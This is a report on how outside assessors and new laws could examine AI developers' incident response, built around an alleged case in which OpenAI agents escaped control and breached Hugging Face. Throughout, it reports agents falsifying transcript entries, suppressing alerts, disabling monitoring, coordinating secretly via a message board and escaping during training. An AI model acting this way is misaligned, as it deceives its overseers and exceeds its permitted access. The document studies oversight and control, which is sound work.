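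The investigators also estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press article reprinted by Broadband Breakfast, adds that, according to the state, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Assessors who use a developer's logs to measure its response should therefore ask for a copy that the agents could never have accessed.

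OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The best-known outside review of the incident therefore did not assess the incident response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and they did not check its claims. OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike is a security firm retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, not an independent assessor. Most of the response timeline above thus rests on OpenAI's own account.

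The alert on 27 June and the server failure in early July, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack, also received little outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later.

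OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation. They wrote that it had not. They admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

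A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. The criticism is fair with regard to the incident response, but with six days and over a thousand transcripts, the investigation gave the public a much fuller account of the agents' behaviour than it would otherwise have had.

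### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical report describes several changes to its incident response. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying model behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

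This is a clear improvement because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. But it might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert was genuine, and the responders let the test continue even though they had correctly identified the cause. A written rule requiring a pause when agents coordinate without authorisation would have been more useful, but OpenAI was still working on its severity triggers when it published the report.

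OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart is especially important because the agents got out again so quickly after 7 July. OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company and an automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page, so an assessor would have to return later to see whether they work.

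The company also claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could test this by running the monitoring system on the saved records. The test should also include records from ordinary experiments, because a system that raised alerts constantly would have caught the attack, but staff would soon learn to ignore it.

OpenAI's new procedures faced a real test within a month. On 20 September, another agent allegedly escaped during training, and five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days could be long enough if OpenAI found and fixed the cause. To judge that,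 an assessor would need to know what conditions OpenAI set for restarting and whether it met them.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Infobae, relaying NBC News, reports that only 27 of these cases were public, so more than 50 were not if both numbers are right.

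No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported to the state, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In the reply the Associated Press quoted, he did not address the number 80.

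An assessor can learn little about preparedness from the number alone. Some of the 80 cases could involve agents that briefly opened a forbidden web page, while others could be as serious as the Hugging Face attack. A company with better monitoring will also find more cases. A dated list would be far more useful, since an assessor could calculate how long OpenAI took to notice each case, stop it and tell those affected.

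The California Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The METR and Redwood researchers had no legal power, but they got over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, because OpenAI had invited them and agreed on the questions. If the state's account is accurate, outsiders got the best evidence about matters OpenAI was willing to have examined.

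### Before and after an incident

An advance assessment would probably have missed the worst failure in the Hugging Face case. One set of responders found the message board in June, but the leaders handling the next incident in July did not know about it. A plan could be good, and each team could perform well in its own drill, without anyone noticing that information did not pass between them. A review after an incident can trace what people knew day by day.

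Such a review can also look for the underlying cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably fix it. Investigators can do this work only after the behaviour has appeared, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

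Outsiders can review only incidents that somebody has noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its old tests in July, outsiders would have had nothing to review. An assessor working before an incident could secretly stage an agent's escape, as in the European bank tests, and find out whether the developer notices.

The Hugging Face attack tested only part of OpenAI's incident-response plan. OpenAI says that the attack did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, so its staff never had to decide whether to cut off paying customers. That might have been much harder than stopping an internal test. The attack also revealed little about how quickly OpenAI would notice stolen model weights. An advance assessment should examine both this and the decision to cut off customers.

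Some of the missed warnings would have been easy to catch in advance. In early June, an assessor could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff what they would do if agents in a hacking test started sending each other messages. If the staff had said they would let the test continue, OpenAI would have had several weeks to write a better rule.

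## The access outside assessors are given inside AI developers

An assessor can question on-call staff only if the developer allows it. Until recently, AI companies mostly brought in outsiders to test models shortly before release, so those outsiders had little reason to meet the people who handle emergencies. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to non-public material. The terms affect how much embedded assessors could learn about incident response, though neither company invited them mainly to study it.

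### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such arrangements. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified statements. The last column below is an inference about what each level would reveal about incident response.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence and status | What an assessor could learn about incident response |
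|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company supplies, mainly about a particular system | Lowest of the four; the best current practice in January 2026 | What the plan requires and how the company says it works |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | Higher; a near-term goal for the leading developers | How staff handled past alerts, from records and interviews |
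| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher still; not yet feasible | Whether different teams' records and accounts agree |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with the fewest assumptions | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Whether the company hid an incident or staged its evidence |

The difference between the first two levels matters most for now. An AAL-1 assessor visiting OpenAI in early July might have read a sensible response plan and approved it. With AAL-2 access, the assessor could have followed the 27 June alert through the company and found that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' message board.

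More time inside a company would help assessors, but even a long audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding that the night team leader can order a shutdown should lapse when the company reorganises the night team. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with continuous automated checks and extra reviews after serious incidents.

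The proposal would also have auditors examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models. This part is the most relevant to incident response, because testing a model can't show whether two teams talk to each other. Several of its authors work at organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the idea. That is a reason to look at how developers see the job too, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

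In a 2025 account, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the developer's claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. Assessors in the third role focus less on judging the developer's claims and may just help it design a test.

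This account covers what models can do and whether safeguards work, and explicitly excludes broader auditing. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The forum also concedes that documents describe intended designs but reveal little about performance under stress, which is the difference between design and operating effectiveness.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, the day California sued the company. All four are studying some aspect of alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend.

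| Assessor | Question | Material available | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, code and monitoring records | Two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own checks miss? | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Public findings after redaction |
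| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents | A public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

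The four do different jobs. Transluce is checking OpenAI's work, and METR is looking for problems that OpenAI's checks may have missed. Apollo does some of both. Goodfire is closer to the forum's idea of extra expertise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's researchers may do excellent work, but a customer shouldn't count them as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

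Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, they will do about 500 days of work in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a broader assessment intended for early 2027.

METR can choose what to investigate within the selected training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. This lets its assessors follow up unexpected findings without renegotiating the question. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the scope of that work was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) described the agreements.

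OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment from it. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments of developers either, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it free access to their models.

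### Talking to staff

Rules on interviews matter especially for incident response, because much of what people know about an emergency is never written down. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Follow-up questions about confidential information go through OpenAI. If other employees approach the researchers, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

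Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in a company attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an assessor working under these rules asks an engineer whether she can stop a training run at night. She says she would need a vice-president's permission and that he rarely answers his phone. The assessor might find the permission requirement in a written policy and publish it. It is more worrying that the vice-president rarely answers, but that probably isn't written down anywhere. If OpenAI refused to attest to it, the public could learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about night-time shutdowns, but not what the engineer had said.

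The case for attestation is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken and the company should have a chance to correct an error before it appears in a public report. But the company can have that chance without controlling whether the statement appears. The assessor could print the engineer's account without her name, next to the company's denial.

Hospital surveyors would learn much less if the hospital chose which nurses they could question. Similarly, an AI developer that picks the interviewees will tend to pick people who know the incident-response plan well, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

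Assessors also need somewhere to take a dispute. Transluce would first go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive its complete findings. Transluce can therefore bypass an obstructive manager, but the final appeal is still to a body within OpenAI's structure rather than to an outside arbiter.

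### What the agreements leave out

None of the four agreements is specifically about incident response. The part of it they cover most is detection. Apollo will test, among other claims, whether models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. This could uncover an incident that OpenAI missed, as Anthropic's search of its own old tests did. A METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring could show which kinds of misbehaviour would raise an alert. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which is a safety decision but not one made in an emergency.

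Nobody has agreed to examine who acts on an alert, how quickly they can stop a model, whom they tell, or what must happen before they restart it. This gap is serious. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but responders let the test continue, so an assessor who studied only the monitoring would have recorded a success.

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI and following its safety tests could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but prevention would have depended on what the outsiders were examining, since someone studying the rewards in a training run would have had little reason to read the on-call log.

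OpenAI could fill part of the gap with little extra effort, now that it provides assessors with devices and a workspace. METR could choose ten past alerts and ask to see what staff did about each one, including any they dismissed. Ten alerts would be too few to measure reliability, but they might well reveal another case like the one in June.

### The promise of employee-like access

The agreements disappointed many researchers because OpenAI had promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded assessors as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

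Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material covered by legal privilege, and details of how the models are built.

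METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Because these assessments can cover incidents, METR could publish a judgement of how Anthropic handled one. An assessor who wanted to know what happens after a night-time alert would find Anthropic's terms much more useful than Apollo's.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, which so far only METR has. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical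 and biological weapons.

METR's access grew gradually. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) drew on non-public evidence from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In November 2026, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted losing the analysis of what might slow that research down. Even the best access any developer has announced can therefore leave readers relying on METR's judgement for some of the most important points.

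Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. He says banks get whole teams with decades of examined process behind them, while six people will struggle to keep up with the reading. His criticism is fair for an audit of the whole company, but incident response is a smaller subject, and six people could probably cover much of it if they had no other work.

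On 14 October, METR set out the terms it considered suitable. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

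Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. For incident response, this could be her most important objection, because messages show who knew about a problem, when they learned of it and whether they told anyone.

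OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

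That is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, and these assessors will see things outsiders have rarely seen. But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. An employee can message a colleague in another team without checking whether the company has approved the conversation.

### The dismissed researchers

The rules on talking to outsiders were already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. In early October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

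Korbak says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He says nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

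OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give a more specific reason.

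Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three researchers shared. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later, although for less than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could make assessments harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The remaining staff know that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside assessors, but OpenAI hasn't explained publicly exactly what those colleagues did wrong. A cautious engineer will therefore tell assessors as little as possible, even about a shutdown procedure that doesn't work. Clear written rules on what employees may tell assessors would protect the company's secrets and the staff. Anthropic's short list of exceptions is a good model because an employee can remember it during a conversation.

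### Good reasons for limits

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and an assessor with broad access is another person a thief or hostile government could target. Assessors may also work with several developers, and AI companies worry about assessors' staff taking information to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding details of how its models are built, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the company will generally try to share them when an assessment really needs them.

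These concerns are weaker for much of the evidence about incident response. A competitor would learn little about building a model from the time an alert arrived or how long staff took to respond. Exact shutdown triggers are more sensitive, but an assessor can check them on site and publish only the conclusion.

Customer data needs different treatment. An assessor reviewing the night team's diagnosis in the antiviral case would need to see some customers' requests but would rarely need the customers' names, so the developer could remove the names first.

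Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. It could especially limit assessors' access after an incident, when lawyers often direct the investigation. But privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an assessor could still ask for the original logs and interview the people who were on duty.

It makes sense for Anthropic to read SecureBio's findings before publication, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might be more useful to an attacker than to the public. But a general right of approval could also let Anthropic block findings that are merely embarrassing. A right to remove only hazardous details would address the danger just as well.

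### Ways to work within the limits

A developer can let assessors read sensitive material on site without letting them take it away. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, in a separate exercise on OpenAI's monitoring. Each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team. They also propose using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. However, AI agents made serious mistakes when they analysed the Hugging Face transcripts, which is a reason for caution.

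Assessors can also restrict what their own colleagues learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only certain staff may see. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. This should reassure developers, but if the people who see Anthropic's incidents can't talk to those who see OpenAI's, METR may miss a weakness that both companies share.

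Redactions matter less if readers know about them. The recent arrangements differ considerably on this point.

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | What the assessor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's monitoring exercise at OpenAI | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
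| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

The first arrangement is the weakest for the public, because a reader can't tell a complete summary from one with an important gap. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, and the later agreements provide it. Transluce also has to leave out all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is awkward because customers never see those models.

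An assessor should also say what it could not check. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If an assessor reported that a company had declined to share a year of shutdown records, a customer would know to ask why. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR similarly tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

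An assessor cannot learn from any of this whether the company later fixed the problems. After the exercise in July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. An agreement could give the assessor a few extra days, some months later, to check the fixes.

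## Laws and proposals that would require assessment and approve the assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave outside assessors access and negotiated the terms with them. A law could give assessors a right to that access and determine who is qualified to assess. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most capable AI models, but Congress had not.

| Instrument | Status | Incident response | Outside audit and auditors |
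|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published response process, incident reports | No audit required |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed | – | Framework for organisations that can assess AI models |
| AB 1405 (California) | Signed | – | State register of AI auditors, with standards for them |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No audit required |
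| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed | Incident reports | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Incident reports; the code adds a security response team | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill in committee | Published response process, incident reports | Yearly audit, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
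| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | Bill its sponsor plans to push next year | Ability to shut systems down | – |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Controls to find and fix problems promptly | Auditor of the company's choice |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

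Democrats will then control both houses. But President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the rest of the bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

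The bill could also weaken existing state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois's audit requirement might therefore be overridden before the first audit takes place. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

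### Plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require almost the same thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of such a document. Its section on critical safety incidents covers detection and triage, investigation and response, and reporting to outsiders. SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting to the authorities but lets the company decide how quickly to do everything else.

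A developer can therefore satisfy the law with a fairly weak plan. METR (2025) is a sample framework, based mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on SB 53, written to show what the rules require. METR states that it does not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt something similar, follow it faithfully and still be badly prepared.

As a partial remedy, the FRONTIER Act would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These would cover the part on incident response and could include, for example, a measurable trigger for a shutdown or a named role with the authority to order one.

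The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push in the next Congress, would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In California, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom went further on 18 November and recommended that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. An untested shutdown system may fail, for example because the team on duty lacks the right password. This is the only proposal here that would clearly have a developer perform part of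 its response, although the legislature hasn't yet enacted it.

### Incident reports

| Instrument | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours instead of 15 days |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious security breaches, including stolen model weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
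| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

All of these deadlines start at some point after the developer knows about the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice. OpenAI would have met every one of them in the Hugging Face case, since it told the public a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline, but it would have met a 15-day deadline if it learned of the access on 26 August or later.

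The FRONTIER Act counts its deadline from when a developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is a good rule because a company can't gain time by delaying its final conclusion. An assessor can also check when the developer had enough information, since internal messages and alert logs show what staff knew and when.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both kinds of incident, so its 72-hour rule would cover many incidents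 that SB 53 does not.

Incident reports under California's SB 53 would also be more useful if they included the times of detection and containment. According to Counsel Stack, which publishes California's code, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of this without giving either time. Adding both would take almost no effort, and over several years the state would learn whether developers were getting faster.

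Outsiders would see little of this information. The FRONTIER Act makes the reports confidential, and the yearly summaries to Congress, which begin in 2028, leave out the companies' names. A business might still have to rely on other laws, such as data breach laws, to find out that an agent had broken into its servers.

### What an auditor would have to check

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two audit duties. A developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework and describe any important departures from it.

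When the monitoring tool flagged the agents' message board on 27 June, responders assessed the alert and wrongly decided that the test could continue. If OpenAI's framework at the time had promised only that staff would assess alerts quickly and take appropriate action, a compliance auditor would probably have found that the responders followed it. The responders could not have used such a framework to recognize their mistake.

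This kind of audit gives developers another reason to keep their plans vague, because a company that promises only to act "promptly" is almost certain to pass. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would help only if they included time limits or other measurable conditions.

The compliance auditor would at least have to examine the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. That would be a good point at which to ask who can order a shutdown. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the federal draft built on the Illinois audits, so those audits probably resemble the federal compliance audit.

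The second duty would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed assessor that would report at least every six months. The IVO would judge the adequacy of the framework and of the company's governance, monitoring and handling of the risks it finds. Judging adequacy is much more useful for assessing incident response, because an IVO could trace the handling of the 27 June alert through to its outcome and conclude that the framework needed a rule about agents that coordinate without permission.

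However, the bill doesn't require the IVO to watch an exercise. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own assessment methods, and the government would set minimum requirements, so either could add exercises. If neither did, an IVO might approve a developer's incident response after only reading about it.

The standard the IVO would apply is also awkward for assessing incident response. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This doesn't help an assessor decide whether four hours is too long for a shutdown. It also implies that a developer may accept more risk from a model that is expected to be more useful, even though a more useful model is no easier to shut down.

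The rules on access are stronger than the terms OpenAI has agreed with its assessors. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and each report would list any important limits on what the IVO could see. The government would get the report when the company does. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that is enough. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. The Hugging Face investigators had to leave out OpenAI's response because they had agreed with OpenAI to examine other questions. An official with this power could have ordered an assessment that covered the response.

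The EU and the White House ask for less. The EU's code has outside evaluators test models, with some exceptions, and calls for independent reviews of security. A company could pass both without anyone checking how it would respond if one of its own agents went out of control. Trump signed the Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. It has an outside auditor assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which is a sensible test of operating effectiveness. But the National Law Review points out that the one-page document sets no testing methods and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

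ITPro reported that OpenAI has described its November agreements with outside assessors as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Those agreements mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice if they misbehaved. A company can therefore claim to be fulfilling the Accord without anyone assessing what its staff do after an alert.

### Approving the assessors

AB 1405 takes the lightest approach, a public register. It covers auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A register costs little and makes auditors easy to find, but registration on its own is weak evidence of competence. A customer would still want to know whether a registered auditor had ever examined a company's emergency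 response.

Licensing is more demanding. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private organisations to regulate companies to achieve them. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a version built around independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield also sat on Newsom's panel, which recommended that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise.

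Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for detailed rules, so a law should set one standard and let licensed organisations compete to find better ways to check whether developers meet it. This argument has some merit, because nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a developer would notice an escaped agent, and an IVO that invented a good method could win business with it. A legislature writing the tests in 2024 would probably have concentrated on what models say in conversation and missed agents that use a shared server as a message board.

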